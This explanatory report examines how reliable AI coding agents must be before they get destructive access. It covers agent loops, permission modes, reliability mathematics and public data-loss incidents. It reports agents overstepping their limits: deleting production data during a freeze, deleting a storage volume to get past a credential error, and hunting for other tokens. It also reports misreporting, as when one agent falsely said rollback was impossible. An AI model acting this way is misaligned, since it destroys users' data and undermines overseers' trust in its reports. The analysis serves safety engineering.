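# How reliable must an AI agent be before it is given destructive access?

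## What is a destructive action, and how can an agent take one?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that turn its text into commands, file edits or calls to other programs' interfaces (APIs). With coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a person types a request, and the agent reads files, changes code and runs programs until it has a result. Some companies also use agents to maintain live systems, which includes deleting old branches of code, rolling back releases and revoking access. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such jobs as routine and warns that one command aimed too broadly can drop a database "with no clean undo". In 2026, an agent at PocketOS reportedly deleted the production database along with its backups.

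Deciding how reliable an agent must be before it gets destructive access means considering both how often it fails and how much harm a failure would do. Both are hard to understand without knowing how a model's output becomes an action.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that when a model "uses a tool", it proposes a call that it cannot execute itself, and a separate program, the harness, executes it. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) traces this cycle through a user's harmless request for Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

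1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, its own standing instructions, a list of available tools and a note of the folder in which the agent is working.
2. The model returns a tool call: run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file.
3. The harness runs the command on the computer and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and returns another tool call, for example an edit to the file.
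5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user in place of a tool call, in this case a report that the diagram is in the file.

Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it reaches the last step. The bare loop handles `cat README.md` and `rm README.md` (which deletes the file) the same way, passing each to the shell as a short string. A person or a second program can review a command before it takes effect only if someone has built a review between the second and third steps.

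### Where the power to destroy comes from

A model in a chat window with no tools cannot delete anything. It can act only through the tools its harness gives it, and for most coding agents the main tool is the shell, the command line through which a user can start any program on the machine. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could run. It works with the user's own permissions, so an engineer who can drop the company's production database from a laptop gives an agent the same ability by starting it on that laptop, unless another control prevents it.

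Credentials let an agent act on systems beyond the machine it runs on. An API token is a string of characters that identifies its holder to a remote service, and anyone who presents it can do whatever it allows. Tokens often sit in configuration files and environment variables, where a program running as the user can read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching those places for other tokens. An agent's capabilities therefore depend on every credential it can reach, including ones the user has forgotten. One countermeasure is to keep the real credentials out of its reach. In the hosted environment that Xu and colleagues describe, the model and its container receive only placeholders, and a proxy inserts the real values into requests to approved destinations.

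Users can extend an agent's reach further by connecting it to outside services through MCP servers, small programs that present a service to the model as a set of callable tools. A sandbox, which restricts the files, networks and services an agent can reach, does not necessarily cover these tools. Bolin states that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails. So an agent whose shell cannot write outside one folder may still be able to delete records in a remote database if its user has connected a tool that can delete them.

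### Destructive, irreversible, and the difference between them

A destructive action deletes, overwrites or disables something of value. Examples include erasing a file, silencing an alert and revoking a colleague's access. People often ask for deletions, so a destructive action is not in itself a fault. The fault is overstepping, which means that the agent, on a task with no attacker involved, acts on the wrong target or beyond what the user authorised.

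An action is irreversible when nobody can restore what it changed with the means at hand and with acceptable effort and expense. This depends on the circumstances as well as the action, so the command to delete a customer list, for example, is not enough to determine whether the deletion is irreversible.

If the list is a file under version control (a system such as git, which stores past states of a project) and someone has committed the current version, one command restores it. If the agent damaged the file with its built-in editing tool, the user can rewind to a snapshot that Claude Code took just before the edit. Anthropic says these snapshots do not track changes made through shell commands, so if the agent ran `rm` on a list that nobody had committed or copied, neither git nor the rewind function can restore it. The snapshots also cannot cover databases, APIs or deployments. If the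 list is a table in a production database, the company can recover it only from a backup, and even with a recent one it loses some hours of work and any changes made since the backup ran.

OpenAI designed Codex to account for this dependence on surroundings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex checks at launch whether a folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends a setting in which the agent edits files and runs commands there without asking. If not, it recommends read-only access. The model is equally fallible in both folders, but version control makes its mistakes easier to undo. Codex's default sandbox also makes the `.git` directory read-only, which protects the project's history that git stores there, inside the same folder where the agent can delete files.

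The harm a destructive action can do also depends on its blast radius, which is everything the action can affect if it goes wrong. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) cite a failure documented by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which an agent told to "get rid of" a specific record deleted the entire database table. Ji and colleagues distinguish operations on a contained, low-impact surface from the same operations on shared or production systems, where a mistake affects other people.

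### Failure per step, per task, and destructive failure

Figures on agent reliability refer to at least three different rates, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion. Suppose an agent is asked to remove one stale branch from a shared code repository.

The step success rate, *p*, is the chance that the agent does one step of the task correctly, so failure per step is 1 − *p*. If the agent lists the branches from the wrong folder, that step has failed, but the error message goes into the next prompt and the agent will often recover. Failure per task is the chance that the user does not get the result they asked for, for example because the agent stops before deleting the stale branch. The destructive failure rate, *q*, is the chance that one task, run with destructive access, ends in an unauthorised destructive action, such as deleting a colleague's branch.

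An agent can complete a task and do damage in the process, so *q* is not just a small part of the task failure rate. Ji and colleagues observe that an agent that force-deletes a protected branch has, by the usual scoring, "done the task". Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, drawing on work by Kapoor and colleagues, point out that current graders for web agents also give the same score, zero, to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card. A benchmark score of 90% is therefore compatible with almost any value of *q*, and a cautious agent with a poor score may be much safer than a high-scoring one when left unsupervised with a database.

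Measuring the difference takes another kind of test. Ji and colleagues compare the state of the test environment before and after each run. They record separately whether the agent carried out the intended action on the intended object, whether it touched a wrong object, and whether it went beyond the necessary scope. These figures are still not quite *q*, because an agent that labels the wrong ticket has overstepped without destroying anything.

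The loss, *L*, is the harm from one unauthorised destructive action after whatever recovery is possible, so the expected loss per task is *q* × *L*. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of dangerous actions that a human or automated reviewer stops before they run. If *q* is the rate without a reviewer, and a task contains at most one dangerous action, a reviewer lowers the rate to *q*(1 − *c*).

Engineers often express reliability in nines. Three nines is 99.9% success, or one failure in 1,000, and five nines is 99.999%, or one in 100,000. The count means little without knowing what kind of success it measures. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks has less than one nine of task success, but it may have four nines of avoiding destruction, meaning *q* is 1 in 10,000.

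With invented but plausible numbers, a company whose agents run 500 tasks a day at that *q* would see an unauthorised destructive action about once every 20 working days. That rate would be a nuisance if *L* is ten minutes spent restoring files from git, but intolerable if *L* is the loss of the customer database. Anthropic tested Claude Code's automated reviewer on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it missed 17%, which gives a *c* of about 0.83. At that catch rate, the company would have an accident about once every 118 working days. This value of *c* is rough because it comes from only 52 cases, and it would hold for the company only if its agents' dangerous actions resembled those in the test.

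### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent works towards the user's actual goal but takes initiative that the user would not approve, for example by using a credential that it happened to find or by deleting something that stood in the way.
- Honest mistakes: the agent acts on a wrong assumption about the blast radius. It treats a shared resource as a test copy, or someone else's branch as its own.
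- Prompt injection: someone has planted instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and these divert the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

The concern here is overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, the causes of accidents in ordinary work. Prompt injection and misalignment need a different analysis. An attacker can study a safeguard and look for an input that defeats it, so a failure rate measured on everyday tasks is a poor predictor of how often the agent will fail under attack.

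Overeagerness and mistakes are harder to tell apart in practice than in the list. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic counts this as overeager, but it could equally be called a misreading. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else. Both requests were innocent and rather vague, and both times the agent decided by itself what the user meant and took a destructive action. Asking which branches or which job the user meant would have taken the user a few seconds.

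### From approving every action to approving none

Since the harness sits between proposal and execution, it can pause for a person's approval, a safeguard known as confirmation. Two separate controls are at work in current products. Permission settings, or an approval policy, decide when the agent must stop and ask, while a sandbox decides what a command can reach once it runs. Going by Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, its later revisions and OpenAI's documentation, Claude Code and Codex offer these settings among others:

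| Setting | What runs without asking a person |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reads only |
| Codex, read-only | Reads only |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Reads, file edits and common file commands, including deletion with `rm`, inside the working folder |
| Codex, Auto preset | Reads, edits and commands inside the workspace; no network access |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Nearly everything, after an automated reviewer has checked the riskier actions |
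| Claude Code, "don't ask" | Reads and tools that the user approved in advance; the harness refuses everything else |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no reviewer |
| Codex, full access (`--yolo`) | Everything, with no sandbox |

The number of prompts a user sees is a poor guide to the risk. "Don't ask" and "bypass permissions" both run without interrupting anyone, but "don't ask" is a locked-down setting for scripts, while "bypass permissions" removes almost every check. "Accept edits" is riskier than it looks because it lets the agent delete files in the working folder through the shell. Claude Code's snapshots do not record shell deletions, so a user in that mode depends on having committed the work to git.

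Commonly used settings now ask users for permission less often. Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it built auto mode because people stop paying attention when they have to approve so many. Anthropic says auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan. Its default rules block, among other actions, production migrations, mass deletion in cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Anthropic adds that the mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review on sensitive operations. Codex's default relies more on containment. The operating system confines commands to the workspace and keeps the network off, and the agent must ask before going beyond those limits.

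Anthropic tells users to bypass Claude Code's permissions only in isolated environments such as containers, where the agent cannot damage the host system. Even with permissions bypassed, Claude Code normally holds back an `rm` command that it recognises as targeting the root of the file system or the user's home directory. In a terminal, the user has two minutes to approve the command before Claude Code refuses it. Recent versions let the user switch off this prompt too. The check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, so other commands can delete the same directories without triggering it.

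## What happened when agents destroyed real data?

Between July 2025 and November 2026, four people publicly reported that an agent had deleted their data without being asked to. A fifth case, involving a Swedish television series, is included only provisionally because the broadcaster denies that an agent did the damage. Most of the evidence consists of posts by the people who lost the data and news stories based on those posts, so the source of each detail matters.

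### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was testing the coding agent of Replit, a development platform. According to Fortune's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025), the system was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to production (the live systems that users depend on). The agent still deleted production data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

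Fortune mentions no task that required a change to the database, and there should have been none during a freeze. The freeze was evidently not technically enforced, because an agent in the development environment could still write to the live database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed that the agent had done so and wrote that it "should never be possible". The company's new safeguards included automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback (returning a system to an earlier state) and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

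After the deletion, the agent wrote that rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data manually, and he came to think that the agent had either fabricated its answer or not known about the recovery options. An owner who believed the message might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

Lemkin's account is the source for the freeze, the agent's messages and the number of records. Masad's statement confirms that the agent deleted the data and that it reached production from development. None of the later cases has as much corroboration.

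### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, used Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and he rented servers and storage from a cloud provider called Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) follows the post in which Crane described the loss. The events went roughly like this:

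1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for testing changes before they reach customers.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch that blocked the task.
3. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume (a unit of storage), which nobody had asked it to do.
4. It sent the deletion as a single API call. Railway's command-line tokens carried permissions across all environments, and the API asked for no confirmation.
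5. The volume held the production database. It also held that database's backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, so everything went in nine seconds.

PocketOS still had a three-month-old full backup. Crane spent hours helping customers reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He blamed Railway's design more than he blamed the agent.

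In a post dated 25 April, Crane wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", so on 24 April. Reports differ on what the agent had been asked to do and how much data was recovered.

Jacobs (2026) writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that PocketOS was using the agent against live infrastructure and had not kept it strictly in a test environment. This and Crane's account can both be true, because the agent was working in staging with a token that reached production. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". In Crane's account, the agent was wrong about how to get past an obstacle and about what the volume contained. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated, so it is weak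 evidence against Crane's account.

The OECD summary also states that the agent deleted all backups. Crane claimed only that it deleted all *volume-level* backups, and both news articles mention an older copy that survived, which must have been stored somewhere other than the deleted volume. Jacobs calls the loss of the intervening months' data permanent, but he also describes the team rebuilding those records from outside systems. The 30-hour outage in the OECD entry doesn't indicate how much data was recovered.

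The reports agree that one API call deleted the production volume and the backups on it, and that an older backup remained. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the reports all go back to the same post. It is unclear how much data was permanently lost. Tom's Hardware and Jacobs both describe a recovery still under way, and Railway had offered Crane no solution at that point.

### The 48,000 files, September 2026

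Crane's agent did something he hadn't asked for and would have refused. In September, a developer lost far more files, although the agent was following its instructions and had taken a precaution.

The developer maintained software for analysing historical data on stock options and gave Claude Code eleven repairs to make. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *I broke something*, he had told it to leave the original files alone. The first ten repairs went well. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report on the case, the eleventh called for a fresh test copy of the software, where the agent was to make and check its fixes without touching live data.

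The agent had to delete the old copy before making a new one. The old copy was a folder containing 7,332 ordinary files and 614 directory junctions. A junction is a Windows feature that looks like a folder but leads to another folder on the same computer, and these junctions led to the developer's working files. The agent wrote its own deletion script in Python and included a check for symbolic links, which are a similar kind of pointer. The check did not stop the script at junctions, so the script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

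The agent's script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds and finished before anyone could have noticed. Of these files, 48,218 (87%) belonged to the live project, which the agent had instructions to protect. The agent itself reported the damage in a message telling the developer to stop and read.

The project was under version control with git, but the script also deleted the parts of the `.git` folder that store file contents. An index of 7,221 file paths survived, so git could still list the files but not restore them. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, a Turkish report, found no firm information on how much the developer recovered. Reddit commenters suggested file-recovery software and Windows shadow copies, and many faulted him for not keeping a copy of the repository on a remote service such as GitHub.

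Every detail here comes from the developer's own account and the logs he published. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* used the word "allegedly" and noted that the Reddit post was no longer up. The technical account is coherent, and confusing junctions with symbolic links is a believable programming error, but nobody outside the conversation has confirmed what happened.

### The Challenge Sverige, October 2026

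The television case is the least certain. The production company Mastiff makes the Swedish reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* for the broadcaster TV4. In October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing anonymous sources, that Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

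TV4's explanation changed over the course of the story. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, in Russian, gives the order:

- A spokesman for the show first blamed a technical failure, and TV4 said that it knew nothing of any AI involvement. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.
- Mia Lindqvist, TV4's programme director, then said that this was not a case of an AI agent acting on its own. The main problem, in her view, was that Mastiff's backup had failed.
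- Later, TV4 announced that its investigation had traced the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, and not to AI.

News outlets interpreted Lindqvist differently. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* judged that she had not fully ruled AI out, whereas Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, drawing on Euronews, quotes her saying flatly that the claim was untrue. The two versions of events may conflict less than they seem to, because if an employee gave an agent unrestricted access to the server, someone could fairly call that a human error. But TV4 has not released the details of its investigation, and Aftonbladet's sources have not identified themselves publicly.

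Nobody has published what task the agent had, if there was an agent, or what command deleted the files. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* guesses from the reported access that file management may have been part of the agent's job. The parties agree that the edit was gone and the backup had failed, but the raw footage survived, so editors could recut the season from the beginning.

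### William Baude's lecture notes, November 2026

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, he found a message that the agent had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and a year of class notes from 2023. The agent had found one wrong page reference (485 instead of 484) but had not corrected it. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox or whether it should retry from the browser.

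Baude posted a screenshot of the exchange on 6 November, according to IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记*. It shows what the agent wrote but not the command that deleted the files. He later said he had not asked for any files to be tidied or rearranged. Prothom Alo's report on the deletion, in Bengali, notes that the model version and the cause are unknown, so we cannot confidently attribute the deletion to overeagerness or to a mistake about scope. The agent clearly had permission to delete files unrelated to page numbers.

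NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that the professor recovered everything using Dropbox's version history, which keeps earlier versions of a user's files on the company's servers.

PocketOS also had recent backups, but where they were stored explains most of the difference in outcome. Both agents deleted something important without warning the owner, and a folder of lecture notes is not inherently easier to restore than a database. But deleting a file from a Dropbox folder leaves the file's history in place, whereas deleting a Railway volume, on Crane's account, also deletes the backups on it. The loss *L* was therefore smaller for Baude, who ended up with every file, than for Crane, who had to work with his customers to reconstruct bookings by hand.

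The agent may still have been able to reach Baude's copies, however. It offered to retry from the browser, which suggests that it could open his Dropbox account there, and a person signed in to such an account can usually do more than restore files. The notes survived because no single command removed both the files and their history. An agent that was trying to clear space in the account and misjudged what was safe to remove might have done more damage.

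### What an agent's confession is worth

Several of these agents wrote what read like admissions of guilt. When Crane asked for an explanation, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed, had not verified and had "violated every principle I was given". Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned no results, and Baude's wrote that it had been careless. These passages featured heavily in the coverage, and readers could easily take them as the only first-hand accounts of what happened.

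When Crane asked his question, the harness added it to the end of a transcript that already contained the deletion and its result, and the model generated text to follow. The transcript contained the model's earlier outputs and whatever the tools had returned, but not the computation that led the model to output a delete command. The model therefore based its explanation largely on material that Crane could read for himself and on patterns from its training data, which contains many human accounts of accidents. It might have given a different reason if he had asked in a different tone.

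An agent's explanation of a deletion can still be correct, and engineers can check parts of it. If the agent writes that it never read Railway's documentation, they can search the transcript for a request that fetched it. They can also confirm that no one had asked for a deletion. They can't check "I guessed", "I panicked" or "I was careless" in this way, because these are claims about an inner process, and fluent, contrite wording is not evidence for them. If the model wrote out its reasoning before the command, that text is better evidence than a later explanation, although it may also leave out what mattered.

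Replit's agent was wrong about rollback, even though the present state of a system is a simpler matter than the causes of the agent's own behaviour. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's message. One false statement doesn't show how often agents give false accounts, but it is reason enough to start an investigation from the logs, checking which command ran, with which credentials, against which target, and what it returned.

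### What the cases have in common

The cases support some parts better than others of the single pattern that coverage tends to suggest, in which the agent misjudges the scope of an action, has more access than it needs, and destroys the backups along with the data.

| Case | Wrong about scope? | Access beyond the task? | Were the copies in the same reach? | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
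| Replit | Unknown | Yes, from development into production | No, the data was recoverable | Owner; the vendor confirms the deletion |
| PocketOS | Very probably | Yes, a token valid in every environment | Yes, apart from one old backup | Owner |
| 48,000 files | Yes | Yes, live files as well as the test copy | Yes, git's history | Owner, in a post since deleted |
| *The Challenge* | Unknown | Reported, but TV4 denies that AI was the cause | Unknown; the backup failed | Anonymous sources |
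| Baude | Unknown | Yes, files unrelated to the task | No, Dropbox kept earlier versions | Owner, with a screenshot |

The clearest evidence of an agent making a wrong assumption about scope comes from the case of the 48,000 files, where the mechanism is known in detail. In the PocketOS case, the most direct evidence that the agent thought the volume was limited to staging is its own confession, which deserves little trust. But deleting the production database could not have fixed a credential mismatch in staging, so the simplest explanation is that the agent was mistaken about what it was deleting.

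In every undisputed case, the agent had more access than it needed. Only PocketOS involved credentials in the strict sense, because a token carried the permission. The developer and Baude had let an agent work with their ordinary rights to their files, as most users do. Agents commonly run with all of their user's permissions, and many of those sessions are harmless, so these cases don't prove that the accidents happened to people with unusually broad permissions. The argument for narrower access is that an agent cannot delete data it cannot reach.

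Where the backups were stored made the most difference to the outcome. Baude and Lemkin recovered their data because a usable earlier version survived the deletion. The developer's git history was in the folder tree that the script was emptying, and Crane's newest backups were on the volume that his agent deleted. Both had copies but suffered a common-cause failure, in which a single event destroys the original and the copy together.

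Both agents also broke instructions. Lemkin had a freeze in force, and the agent acted against it. The developer had ruled out changes to his live files, and the agent wrote a script that changed them by accident. Neither instruction limited what a command could do once the agent had sent it.

### What incidents cannot show

These incidents don't show how often agents destroy data. Estimating *q* requires dividing the number of accidents by the number of tasks run with destructive access, but incident reports cover only some of the accidents and don't count the tasks.

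Even a larger collection of incidents cannot establish how often agents fail without the total number of tasks they ran. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, compiled by Cyera, a company that sells data and AI security software, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. If, hypothetically, these were all the failures in a million tasks, the rate would be about one in 5,300. If they were all the failures in a billion tasks, it would be about one in 5.3 million. The 188 cases are compatible with both rates, but the first would worry any company that runs hundreds of tasks a day, and the second might not. Cyera also has a commercial reason to draw attention to such damage. That does not make its cases false, and a vendor without that interest would still need the number of tasks to calculate a rate.

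The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the number reported publicly, but nobody knows by how much. Whether an incident gets attention depends partly on who was affected. Baude is a well-known scholar, and his post passed two million views even though he lost nothing in the end. Someone less prominent who restored a folder from Dropbox would probably have told only a few colleagues. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about their own accidents, and other losses may go unnoticed for months, until somebody needs the missing file.

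Selection also distorts estimates of severity. The press reports a nine-second deletion that cripples a business, but not an agent that removes the wrong branch and restores it a minute later. A reader who estimated the typical loss *L* from press coverage would probably put it far too high. Their estimate of *q* could be too low or too high, depending on how many tasks they assumed agents had performed.

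The incidents also cannot show which products are safer. Three of the four undisputed cases involved Claude models. These models may be more prone to destructive mistakes, more people may use them for this kind of work, or reporters may be more likely to cover incidents that involve Claude. We cannot tell which without usage figures for each product. For the same reason, the number of reports could grow during 2026 even as agents became safer per task, if people gave them enough additional work.

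Doubts about an incident tend to disappear as the story spreads. TechRadar's first article on the 48,000 files said "allegedly", but its report on the television series a few weeks later stated the deletion as fact. When Tom's Hardware covered Baude in November, it listed the television series among earlier agent accidents, with the word "reportedly" but without TV4's denial. A tally based on such lists could easily count a disputed case as confirmed.

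A single well-documented incident can prove that a failure is possible or reveal that a backup was never independent. But estimating how often the failure occurs requires counting every test run, including those where nothing went wrong.

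## How do errors add up over a long task?

A test usually records only whether each run passed or failed, but a run takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and the agent can make a mistake at any of them. Even a small error rate per step can therefore cause most long tasks to fail. Agents repair some of their mistakes, which considerably slows the build-up of errors, but they can't repair an irreversible deletion.

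### From one step to a whole task

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened at earlier steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It then gets through two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and through *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For a task of 100 steps, this gives:

- If *p* is 99%, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.
- If *p* is 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time.
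- To succeed 99% of the time, it needs a *p* of about 99.99%, the hundredth root of 0.99.

Errors also add up over short tasks. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel applies the formula to a ten-step business workflow, which an agent with a *p* of 90% finishes only 35% of the time. He warns that outages in services that many steps share, such as a login system, will be the main cause of failure unless someone hardens them. The formula doesn't account for such outages because it treats each step's failure as independent.

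The same formula gives the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and solving for *n* gives *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that small gains per step matter more than they appear to. An agent with a *p* of 99% has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Raising *p* to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, extends that to 693 steps. For a task ten times as long, the error rate per step must be about one-tenth as high to keep the same success rate.

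### Ord's half-life model

The number of steps is a poor measure of a task's length, because one agent may do with a single command what another does with five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measures a task by the time a person would need for it. He proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of that human time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

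Writing *T*₅₀ for the half-life, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is (1/2) raised to the power *t*/*T*₅₀. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* gives *t* = *T*₅₀ × ln *s* / ln 0.5. The task length an agent can manage shrinks quickly as the requirement rises:

| Required success rate | Longest task, as a share of the half-life | With a half-life of 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
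| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 h 13 min |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 h 31 min |
| 99% | 1/69 | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 52 seconds |

The same formula, *p*ⁿ, applies when length is measured in minutes of human time instead of steps. If the agent must succeed at every subtask, counting an hour's work as one piece or as sixty gives the same result. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success.

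Ord fitted this curve to results on 170 software and reasoning tasks. It matched them about as well as a curve with an extra parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents at the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### Testing the model on measured horizons

The results came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR runs agents on tasks for which it has human completion times, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* publishes two such lengths, the 50% and 80% time horizons. If the half-life model is right, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

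| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, from the half-life model | 80% horizon, from METR | METR's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures are the ones Ord used. The two GPT-5 figures are from METR's report, as relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The first three rows use METR's original set of tasks, and the last uses its successor, TH1.1.

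A single pair of horizons is weak evidence because the estimates are so uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min. At the bottom of that interval, the half-life model would give an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the 27 minutes that METR estimated. But all four of METR's 80% horizons are shorter than the model's, and the gap is much larger for the newer systems. Someone who planned for 80% reliability by applying the half-life model to Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of nearly five hours would have given it tasks more than three times too long.

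The horizons are uncertain. When METR (2026) moved to TH1.1 in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, although the language models were the same. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, too little to explain the gap for Opus 4.6. For Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and it warns that it cannot reliably measure longer horizons with its TH1.1 tasks.

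METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reportedly adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on tasks that required judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When the models were asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

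METR's original tasks all had results that a program could score, and none involved other agents. Work on a company's live systems is often messier. Using data released by OpenAI and Google, Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents can handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He writes that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. METR's horizons are therefore better read as a measure of performance on tidy tasks than as the length of job an agent can handle in production.

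### How differences between tasks distort the curve

The half-life model treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard for the agent. Real tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and this alone could explain the gap between METR's two horizons.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a half-life of 8 h 15 min on the three quarters of tasks that suit it and 16 minutes on the rest. On tasks of 27 minutes, it succeeds at 96% of those that suit it and 31% of those that don't, for an average of 80%. On tasks of 4 h 49 min, it succeeds at 67% of those that suit it and practically none of the rest, for an average of 50%. These two task lengths match the 80% and 50% horizons METR estimated for Opus 4.5, even though the agent's chance of failing per minute never changes during a task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

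There is good evidence that tasks of equal length differ in how hard they are for an agent. METR runs each agent on the same task several times. If tasks of equal length were equally hard, an agent would often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the attempts all succeeded or all failed for 83% of agent-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

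Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion when they reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Because difficulty changes so little between two and 30 minutes, a small change in success rate in that range moves the horizon a long way. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, at 25 and 27 minutes, both fall within it.

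In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the half-life model's assumption of a constant failure rate after seeing a reanalysis that used the Weibull distribution. This standard curve in survival statistics has an extra parameter, *k*. When *k* is 1, the chance of failing in the next minute stays constant. Below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. In the reanalysis, *k* was below 1 for every AI system and near 0.6 for most, and Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets.

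Zhao shows that a curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from a mix of tasks on which the agent's risk of failure falls, stays constant or even rises over time, so the curve doesn't establish that the risk falls during a task. The agent fails the hard tasks early and the easier ones remain, which lowers the average failure rate along the curve however the risk changes within each task.

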